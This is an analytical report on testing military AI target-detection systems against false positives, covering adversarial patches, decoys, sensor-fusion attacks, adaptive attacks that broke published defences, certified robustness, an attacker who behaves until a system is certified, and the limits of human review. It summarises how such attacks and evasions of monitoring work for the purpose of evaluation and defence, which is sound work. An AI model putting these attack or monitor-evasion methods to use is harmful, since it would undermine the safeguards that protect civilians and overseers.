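In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors that combine a camera with radar. Adding half as many false radar points as real ones lowered the detectors' accuracy scores by about 2% and 7%. Strongly blurring the camera picture cut both scores by about a quarter. The radar attack did little because both detectors relied mainly on the camera and discarded most radar points that did not match something in the picture, so the radar was not an equal check on the camera.

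These scores combine false positives with missed objects, so they do not show which error increased. Zhou and colleagues also attacked only one sensor at a time and did not let the attacker adjust to the defence. An enemy who knows that a weapon compares readings from two sensors would try to deceive both.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated an attack meant to cause false positives. Khan and Hasan inserted a false car or pedestrian at the same position in camera and LiDAR data, so that the two sensors appeared to agree. The detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%), slightly more often for cars than for pedestrians. But they edited the recorded data directly and left the physical attack for future work. An enemy would have to deceive two real sensors within a fraction of a second while the vehicle moved. Agreement between sensors is therefore not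 proof that an object is real, but the study did not measure how often an enemy could produce false agreement in the field.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to hide its wearer from detectors that use both visible light and heat. On average across several detector designs, it succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% in the real world, so the second sensor gave limited protection against an attacker who had planned for it.

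Other defences try to repair the picture before it reaches the detector. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) used an image-generating model to redraw each picture, then replaced the regions that changed most. In a test on 873 of MITRE's photos of printed patterns, the share in which a pattern produced any false object fell from 42.4% to 24.8%, and the share in which it produced the intended object fell from 8.2% to 1.3%.

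Some rival defences caused new false positives. One blacked out suspicious regions, and the detectors then reported the black shapes as objects. Another raised the rate of false objects on the SSD detector from 31.5% to 43.7%. A buyer should therefore ask for a defence's false-positive rate on both ordinary and attacked pictures.

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and designed patterns to survive the redrawing. The defence still worked, because patterns that survived it were worse at fooling the detector to begin with. But they ran this test only on patterns that hide people. The MITRE patterns were made in 2019, six years before the defence, so they were not designed to survive it. The public evidence therefore does not show whether the defence would still reduce false positives against an enemy who knew about it. The method is also too slow for live video.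 It took about a third of a second per picture on a powerful data-centre processor, while a drone's camera may record 25 or more pictures a second.

Nobody has tested these defences publicly on a targeting system in the field. DARPA's SABER exercises could provide such a test, if the agency publishes the results.

### When a military truck looks civilian

Enemies can also endanger civilians without causing false detections, by making their own military vehicles look civilian. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid attack drones in ordinary-looking cargo lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched the drones at air bases. Russian authorities then stopped and searched lorries in several regions, causing traffic queues. Almost all the drivers they stopped were false positives, though the only harm to them was a delay.

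The law of war allows camouflage and decoys. Additional Protocol I forbids fighters to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians, but a breach by one side does not release the other from its duty to protect real civilians. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires an attacker to presume that they are. A detector applies this presumption only if someone builds it in, for example by setting a high threshold for identifying a person as a target.

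In an invented example, 100 military trucks and 900 civilian trucks use a road. The detector finds 90 of the military trucks and wrongly marks nine civilian ones as military. The enemy then disguises 60 of its trucks as civilian ones.

| Situation | Military trucks found | Military trucks missed | Civilian trucks marked | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 90 | 10 | 9 | 1% | 91% |
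| Disguise, same threshold | 42 | 58 | 9 | 1% | 82% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 74 | 26 | 135 | 15% | 35% |
| Disguise, lowest threshold | 90 | 10 | 360 | 40% | 20% |

The disguise alone doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because the civilian trucks look the same as before. It makes the detector miss more targets, and the harm to civilians comes when someone lowers the threshold to find those targets. A test that reports only the false-positive rate at the original threshold would show no effect.

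The number of false positives per additional target also rises with each reduction in the threshold. After the first reduction, the detector finds 32 more military trucks and marks 126 more civilian ones, or about four for each additional target. After the second, it finds another 16 military trucks and marks another 225 civilian ones, or about 14 for each. If the disguise were perfect, the detector could find half of the disguised trucks only by marking half of the civilian ones.

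Retraining can increase false positives without any change to the threshold, which makes the increase easy to miss. For example, if engineers add pictures of captured trucks labelled "military" to the training data, the detector may start marking bread vans as military too. After any such update, testers should run the old and new versions on a large set of ordinary civilian vehicles from the same region and compare the results.

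Testers cannot decide how many civilian trucks are worth one military truck, but they can give commanders the whole table and refuse to certify a single threshold chosen by the maker. They can also measure how much additional information would improve the list. Suppose a drone follows every marked truck for an hour to see where it goes, which confirms 80% of the military trucks and clears 90% of the civilian ones. At the lower threshold, about 59 military and 14 civilian trucks would remain on the list, raising precision from 35% to about 81%. The check would take 209 hours of flying, and the enemy could defeat it by sending military trucks to a market first.

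## What can a test show about an enemy who adapts to it?

A red team that fools the detector has proved that a weakness exists, but a team that fails has shown only that it found none with the time and access it had. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry in research on protecting AI models, where an attacker needs one method that works while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

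Failed attacks cannot be put into the formula for error-free tests to limit what the enemy might achieve, because the formula applies only when the tests are a sample of future cases. Thirty flights without a false positive support an upper limit of about 9.5% on the false-positive rate because they are such a sample. But the enemy will also discard patterns that fail and use whichever one works, so thirty printed patterns that failed to fool the detector don't represent the ones he will use.

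A failed attack is better evidence of a good defence if the attack was strong, and testers can check its strength. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack failed because it was weak rather than because the defence worked. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since he could replace it with a different picture. An attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who cannot. If random changes to a picture cause errors that a careful search missed, the search is faulty.

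A red team on a test range could begin with an exact replica of a tank. If the drone does not mark the replica, the trial has a fault. The organisers could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the detector without telling the team. If the team misses it, its failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that there are none.

### When the enemy chooses the mix

Suppose each scene in a test contains one non-target, and the detector's false-positive rate is 0.1% in ordinary scenes, 2% in scenes with old types of decoy and 30% in scenes with a new type. The overall rate is the average of these three, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs.

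| Scene | False-positive rate | Share of test scenes | Adds to test result | Share of enemy's scenes | Adds to rate in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Old decoys | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| New decoy | 30% | 1% | 0.30% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | About 15% |

The same detector has a false-positive rate 26 times higher in the field than in the test because the enemy uses the new decoy in half of the scenes. A larger test with the same mix would only measure the 0.57% rate more precisely. If the testers had not known about the new decoy, they would have measured a rate of about 0.27%.

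Testers cannot rely on a predicted mix of scenes, because the enemy can change the mix once he sees which decoys attract missiles. He does best by using the most effective decoy as often as he can. The overall rate cannot exceed the highest rate in the table, so an upper limit on that rate holds for any mix of these scenes. Intelligence can tighten this limit. If the enemy can build enough new decoys for only half of the scenes, the overall rate can reach at most about 15%.

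A worst-case rate applies only to a stated set of tactics. Without the new decoy, the worst case in the example is 2%. If every conceivable tactic is allowed, it is close to 100%, because a perfect replica would fool any detector that recognises tanks by their appearance. The threat model therefore has to limit the tactics, for example to decoys that cost less than $5,000 and fit on one truck. Even that set contains far more designs than anyone could build, so there may be a worse tactic than the worst one a red team finds.

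Small samples can also exaggerate the worst decoy's false-positive rate. Suppose testers try 20 decoys in 50 scenes each, and every decoy has a 2% chance of causing a false positive in each scene. There is an 80% chance that at least one decoy will cause three or more false positives, an apparent rate of at least 6%. Testers should retest the worst decoy in new scenes before reporting its rate.

A weapons buyer could object that a worst-case standard is too strict, because the enemy may never think of the new decoy or may prefer to spend his money on hiding real tanks. Commanders can allow for this by checking the resources the red team needed for each tactic and judging which tactics a particular enemy would use. The objection does not justify using the test average, which depends on a mix that the testers chose.

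### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have long studied what happens when attackers examine an image classifier's defences. An attacker with full access to the model usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. He then changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

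Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which supposedly resisted attackers with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to calculate, which left the underlying weakness in place. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly. In six of the seven cases, the defended model's accuracy fell to 9% or less.

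Some of these defences cleaned each picture with a filter that had no usable gradient. The researchers ran the picture through the filter as usual, but ignored the filter when they calculated the gradient. This approximation was good enough because the filter barely changed the picture. Where a defence altered pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, withstood the attacks best. One model trained this way still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

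According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no researchers in 2017 tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, but nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences and defeated every one. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. The successful attacks were generally simpler than the ones those researchers had tried.

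Newer defences have also failed or weakened once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences against altered inputs that later work showed to be ineffective. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a privacy study, one defence cut an attack's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score rose to 0.694 once the attacker adapted.

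These counts don't give a failure rate for all defences, because researchers choose which ones to attack and are more likely to publish successes. The attackers also usually had full access to the model. But the record shows that a maker's own adaptive test is weak evidence, even if the maker is honest and competent.

#### Defences for object detectors

A benchmark of printed patterns is closer to the problem a drone faces. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94,000 pictures. Its main results concern patterns that hide people from a detector, so those results do not include false-positive rates.

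Adaptive attacks easily bypassed some of the defences, but others held up fairly well. One of these, PAD, finds suspicious regions with a large model whose complexity, according to Zheng and colleagues, makes an attack difficult to calculate. They attribute another defence's relative success to randomness. The 2018 researchers defeated several defences that relied on similar obstacles, so a better attack might defeat these two as well. PAD also took about 30 seconds per picture, far too slow for a drone, and sometimes mistook people for printed patterns.

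*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that its own defence also kept its performance against two adaptive attacks. Something similar could often have been reported for the defences that were broken in 2020. An army should have more confidence in such a defence once outsiders have had months to attack it, with a reward for success.

Outside attacks also require less human effort than before. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but AI agents have since begun to carry them out. In early 2025, the best agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of real research defences. A later version of their paper, *AutoAdvExBench*, reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. These were 2025 models, and newer ones can probably break more. Testers can use such agents to search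 for weaknesses before the enemy does, but the enemy can use them too.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical proof that can rule out every successful attack within a stated limit. A red team can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst attack it found. The best-known certification method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far its guarantee extends.

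The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks the classifier to label them all. The most common label wins. If the winning label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the picture smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, the radius is about 1.16.

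The proof works because a small change moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. With two possible labels, a change of size d leaves the winner with a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d ÷ σ). In the example, a change of size 1 could cut the winner's share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. A change of about 1.16 could cut it to 50%.

In practice, nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them from a sample of copies. If all of 1,000 copies receive the same label, testers can be 95% confident that the label's true probability is at least 99.7%. With the same noise, that gives a radius of about 1.37. Taking 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 2, and a drone would have to classify all of them for a single picture.

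Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any change within a given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
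| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Other methods give guarantees without random sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant. If a two-class network's score is 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a radius of 2. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to certify 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, eight percentage points more than the previous best method of this type. The network's accuracy without an attack was 41%.

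#### Why decoys fall outside it

These radii are tiny compared with the changes an enemy can make to a scene. A radius of 1 allows a change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. If a printed cover fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels in a black-and-white picture and changes each pixel by 100 levels, the size of the change is about 20, far larger than any radius in the table.

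Even a much larger radius would not solve the problem of decoys, because a certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same if the picture changes slightly, not that the label is right. If a drone photographs a dummy tank and the classifier labels it "tank", smoothing can validly certify that slightly different pictures of the dummy would produce the same false positive.

An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong label along with a certificate of high robustness. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes attacks that did this with input changes that are large by the mathematical measure but hard for a person to notice.

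Researchers have extended certificates to other kinds of change. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers some geometric changes to a picture, but acknowledges that its certificates cannot account for every possible strategy. Certificates against printed patterns usually apply only up to an assumed maximum number and size of patterns. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, with a single pattern in each picture, two certified defences scored about 69 out of 100 for finding people, while two of the best uncertified defences scored about 87. According to *MRCert* (2026), one common approach, which covers parts of the picture to detect patterns, gives no guarantee once the system is in use.

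A certificate could still be useful against an intruder who slightly alters a drone's video feed. With one, testers could drop small digital changes from the list of tactics the red team must try and spend the time on decoys and covers.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Testers can use the failures they have seen to estimate how many they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

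Suppose a detector makes 200 false positives on 50,000 non-targets, and testers sort the false positives by cause. Some causes, such as wet roofs, appear dozens of times, but six appear only once. The chance that the next false positive will have a new cause is about 6 in 200, or 3%, because if the testers compared each of the 200 with the other 199, six would have a cause not found among the others. False positives with undiscovered causes should therefore occur on about 6 in 50,000 non-targets, or 0.012%.

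A related formula gives a rough minimum for the number of undiscovered causes by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. If six causes appeared once and three appeared twice, at least about six remain undiscovered (36 ÷ 6). These estimates help testers decide when ordinary testing has reached diminishing returns.

Estimates from tests assume that future scenes will resemble the tested ones, but an adaptive enemy can change the scenes. An undiscovered cause of false positives may be rare only because nobody has had a reason to produce it. If an enemy finds that a certain roof covering looks like a tank to the detector, he can put it on hundreds of sheds. The estimate of 0.012% was correct for the old mix of scenes, but it gives no upper bound for the new one.

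The method also fails for a red team's results, because its answer depends on how many times the team chooses to repeat each attack. If the team tries every successful attack only once, every type has appeared once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next success will be new. If the team repeats each one 50 times, the formula gives 0%.

Comparing the findings of two red teams is more informative. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, another finds eight, and four are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain. This calculation assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher. Using teams with different backgrounds, such as camouflage experts and programmers,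 would reduce this bias, but an enemy may still think of something that neither team would.

### An enemy who waits until the test is over

An enemy can withhold his best tactic during testing. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no finite test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until a system passes and then acts. The test results are identical whether or not he exists, so no statistical method can distinguish the two cases.

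The theorem also gives a minimum for the damage such an attacker can expect to cause:

extra errors ≥ H × (v − p) × c

H is the number of decisions after certification that nobody inspects, c is the chance that the system passes the test if nobody attacks it, and v and p are its error rates with and without an attack. In the earlier example, the new decoy raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% in ordinary scenes to about 15%. If the detector has a 95% chance of passing and then examines 10,000 non-targets without inspection, an enemy who holds the decoy back during the test can expect to cause about 1,420 extra false positives (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.149).

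The length of the test does not appear in the formula, so a test ten times as long would give the same result unless it also made good systems less likely to pass. However, the theorem applies only if the attacker knows when the system has passed, nobody can withdraw the certificate, and nobody inspects what happens afterwards. An army can hardly hide that it has started to use a weapon, but it can keep checking the system and withdraw approval.

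Singh tested this remedy on software agents rather than weapons. A monitor kept a running score of the evidence of attack and permanently withdrew the system's approval if the score became too high. The attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current score. Violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24 opportunities to carry out a task. One drawback was that the system carried out fewer tasks, because it stopped working once it lost approval.

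### Retesting a weapon in service

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* calls for assessment to continue after a system enters service, because engineers have no theory for predicting how a machine-learning system will behave outside the conditions they tested. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends red-team attacks on weapons already in service and warns that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match the real threat.

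The Department of Defense manual on operational testing is more specific. It requires the programme manager to write down what will trigger new tests after fielding. The test plan must name the measures that testers will repeat when sensors, data feeds or threats change. Testers must also make it possible to detect promptly when incoming data has drifted from the earlier data, and must support automatic alerts, shutdowns and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

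The manual leaves each programme to decide what triggers a new test. Some triggers are easy to write down, such as a new camera, retrained software or a move to another region. Others should depend on the enemy. If he captures a drone, earlier tests that assumed he had no access to one no longer apply. A photograph of an unfamiliar decoy should also trigger a test, as should a sudden rise in the number of tanks the software reports.

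#### Detecting a change

A unit can notice that the false-positive rate has risen only if someone establishes what the marked objects really were. Suppose the unit checks 20 non-targets a day against another source and raises an alarm if the detector marked any of them. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the unit will have a false alarm on about 2% of days. If the new decoy raises the rate to 15%, the unit has a 96% chance of noticing on the first day. But if the rate rises only to 0.5%, the alarm will take more than ten days on average. An enemy who knows the rule can avoid attention by using the decoy rarely enough.

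Software that flags unfamiliar data needs no outside check, but it may miss a good decoy, because a dummy that closely resembles the tanks in the training data will look familiar. Sending people or another kind of sensor to inspect a random sample of the objects marked as targets is slower but more reliable.

#### The pace in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine suggest that testers may have little time, because a weapon's early results can become useless within one season. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, it hit them 6% of the time. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that internal Ukrainian assessments also showed a drop to below 10%, but over several months. Neither account concerns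 false positives, and it may be easier to jam a GPS signal than to fool a camera.

Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every six weeks, and each one raises the false-positive rate to 15% until engineers respond. If the army takes a week to notice and three weeks to retrain and retest the detector, the decoy works for four weeks out of six, and the false-positive rate averages about 10%. Retraining and retesting in one week instead of three would lower the average to about 5%. If the response takes longer than six weeks, the next decoy arrives before the army has dealt with the last one.

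Quick fixes are therefore valuable, but a hurried one can bring back an old weakness. Testers should keep every decoy and pattern that has fooled the system and run recordings of them through each new version. The same automatic test should include the large set of ordinary civilian vehicles. Live trials can then concentrate on the newest tactic.

Repeated fixes do not necessarily make a system secure. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a self-driving system and a humanoid robot. Over eight rounds, the defending agents found some changes that let the machines recover and continue their tasks, but the results did not establish lasting robustness. Eight rounds are few, but they would take nearly a year in a war if each lasted six weeks.

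#### Limits that do not depend on the tactic

Engineers can also restrict what a weapon does with simple rules that do not depend on the detector. A drone limited to two shots per flight can make at most two wrong attacks per flight, whatever decoy the enemy invents. Testers can prove that the limit works by checking a short piece of ordinary software. A boundary on the map gives similar protection to people outside it, as long as the enemy cannot falsify the drone's position.

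Such limits reduce the number of errors but not the error rate. One hundred drones with two shots each could still make 200 wrong attacks in a day, so the army also needs a limit for the whole fleet. For example, all the drones might stop firing after three confirmed false positives in an hour, until someone reviews the cases.

An enemy can exploit that rule by setting out decoys until the drones stop, then moving his real tanks. The army can make this harder by keeping the number secret or by stopping the drones only in the affected area. Near a town, a pause may be acceptable even if it lets some tanks escape. An automatic shutdown could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, so designers might let the system raise an alarm but leave the weapon on.

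## Does a human check remove the machine's false positives?

Armed forces usually rely on people to catch targeting software's errors. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that in July 2026 House members of both parties introduced a bill that would require a final human decision whenever the American military uses lethal force.

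Suppose the software makes 100 false positives and a reviewer independently catches 90% of them. Only 10 remain. However, a reviewer who can recognise 90% of ordinary civilian vehicles will not catch 90% of the software's mistakes, because the software has already filtered out most of the ordinary vehicles. The ones that reach the reviewer look most like targets, often in the same blurred image or the same outdated database that misled the software. With invented numbers, the result might be:

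| Cause of the false positive | Number | Reviewer's catch rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake that a person can see, such as a tractor marked as a tank | 60 | 90% | 6 |
| An image too poor for either to read | 25 | 40% | 15 |
| An outdated record that both rely on | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 64% | 36 |

Giving a reviewer new information can remove at least as many false positives as adding a second reviewer. A second reviewer with the same material and the same catch rates would still leave about 25 false positives. Giving the first reviewer current satellite images instead would leave 24 if the images exposed 12 of the 15 outdated records.

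People checking a machine's output often overlook that their own judgment rests partly on the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI model's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for the evidence that their own reading shared with the model's.

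### Too much trust, and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In target review, this bias could lead someone to approve a false positive because the software proposed it. It could also lead a crew to overlook a real threat because the software gave no alert.

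Better software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an improved detector made 50 false positives instead of 100, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 64% to 40%, the number remaining after review would fall by only a sixth, from 36 to 30.

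#### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden.

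In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI for target reviewers could therefore do harm if it gives them confidence without teaching them how the system fails.

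Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | +27 points | −7 points |

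Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help. But there were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have changed their answers less often because they were better at recognising aircraft. The 23% and 14% also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so neither figure is a rate of automation bias.

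The participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer of targeting software usually sees the recommendation first and never forms a separate opinion, so the experiment may understate the problem. An army could likewise ask reviewers what they see before showing them the software's label.

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four had all tested experts on realistic tasks, while several of the nine had used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Three of the nine had also tested experts on realistic tasks, but the bias they found was much weaker. A test of target review therefore needs the crews who will do the work.

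#### When people ignore good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting software that is more reliable than one's own judgement. TWZ describes a pilot in an earlier DARPA trial who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Kahn and colleagues also count the Vincennes shootdown as a case of aversion, though the ship's crew seem to have misread their screens rather than distrusted them.

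A person checking a machine's output can give it too little weight and also rely on it too much. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers propose automating the cases in which the AI is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people.

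Having people review only low-confidence detections is risky for targeting, because a detector can be wrong with high confidence, as the Air Force's experimental recogniser was. Reviewers would never have seen many of its mistakes. They need to see some high-confidence detections too, and testers need to know how carefully reviewers check them.

### Ten options in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared crews with and without AI in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the second exercise, held near Las Vegas in July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software to choose an aircraft and a weapon for a target. The teams first watched crews do the job by hand. Crews without the software then competed against crews with it.

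Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, told TWZ that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's options were viable, and he gave no error rate. He partly blamed the two-week preparation sprint, which left too little time to build in checks.

Those times don't include checking the options. If a person needed two minutes to examine each one, ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to devise three of its own. If the crew examined only the first few, it would gain little from having ten.

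The Air Force later published better results from another sprint in the series. It reported that 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people working alone. Comparing the best program with ordinary crews favors the software, but the gap is large and supports the case that software can reduce human error. Neither result measures false positives. DASH-2 began with a target that somebody had already identified, so a plan to bomb a school could have counted as viable if the weapon suited the building.

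### Approval at speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. According to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented a military command or a maker of targeting software.

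Human Rights Watch, one of those organisations, had made a similar argument in June. Its briefing for talks at the United Nations, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argued that speed leaves people less time to verify a target and that automation bias further weakens their judgement.

The pace of American targeting could leave little time for human review. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Project Maven's stated capacity is 5,000 targets a day, and that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. Reviewing 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would fill about 104 eight-hour shifts. One American corps reportedly used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a team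 of 20 dividing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Kane and Chaudhry cite the reported 20-second checks of people whom Lavender had marked as evidence that human review stops working when it is rushed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, requiring a higher level of confidence would have changed more than lengthening the reviews.

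Supporters of these tools argue that people under stress also make mistakes without software. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises their case that AI can improve awareness of a situation and reduce the mental burden on staff. NSCAI, a US government commission, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law of war if people designed, tested and used them properly.

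The argument is sound but incomplete. It rightly compares the combined system with people working alone. If a crew without software would have made 60 false positives on the same job, a combined system that lets 36 through is an improvement. But armies also adopt this software to strike more targets. If the crew handles five times as many targets at the same error rate, the 36 false positives become 180. A tester should report both the errors per target and the errors expected per day.

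### Planting false targets

Testers can measure the human check directly by planting false targets among real ones and counting how many the crew rejects. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

In a hypothetical test, a crew reviews 600 recommendations over several full shifts. Sixty are false targets planted by the testers, and the other 540 are real. The crew knows that the test may include mistakes but not how many or where. It rejects 40 of the 60, a catch rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53 to 78%. Of every 100 false positives like these, roughly 22 to 47 would get through.

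That interval assumes 60 independent decisions. If six reviewers each judged ten planted targets, and two decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 60 decisions would then provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 48 to 82%. Adding reviewers would narrow it more than giving the same six extra targets.

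The planted targets should include errors that the reviewer can't see in the image. If there were 20 of each type, the same 40 rejections might break down like this:

| Planted false target | Rejected | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicle that a person can recognise | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Ambiguous image, but a second source shows civilian use | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% |
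| Outdated record that matches the image | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15–59% |

In this example, the check is weakest against mistakes like the one at Minab. The testers should also use some of the software's own false positives from earlier trials, because errors that people invent may be easier for other people to spot.

#### Careless or merely lenient?

A crew that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so testers must also count the real targets it rejects. Suppose this crew rejects 10% of them. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study such decisions, combines the two rates into one measure of how well people tell false targets from real ones:

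d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of false targets rejected) − Φ⁻¹(share of real targets rejected)

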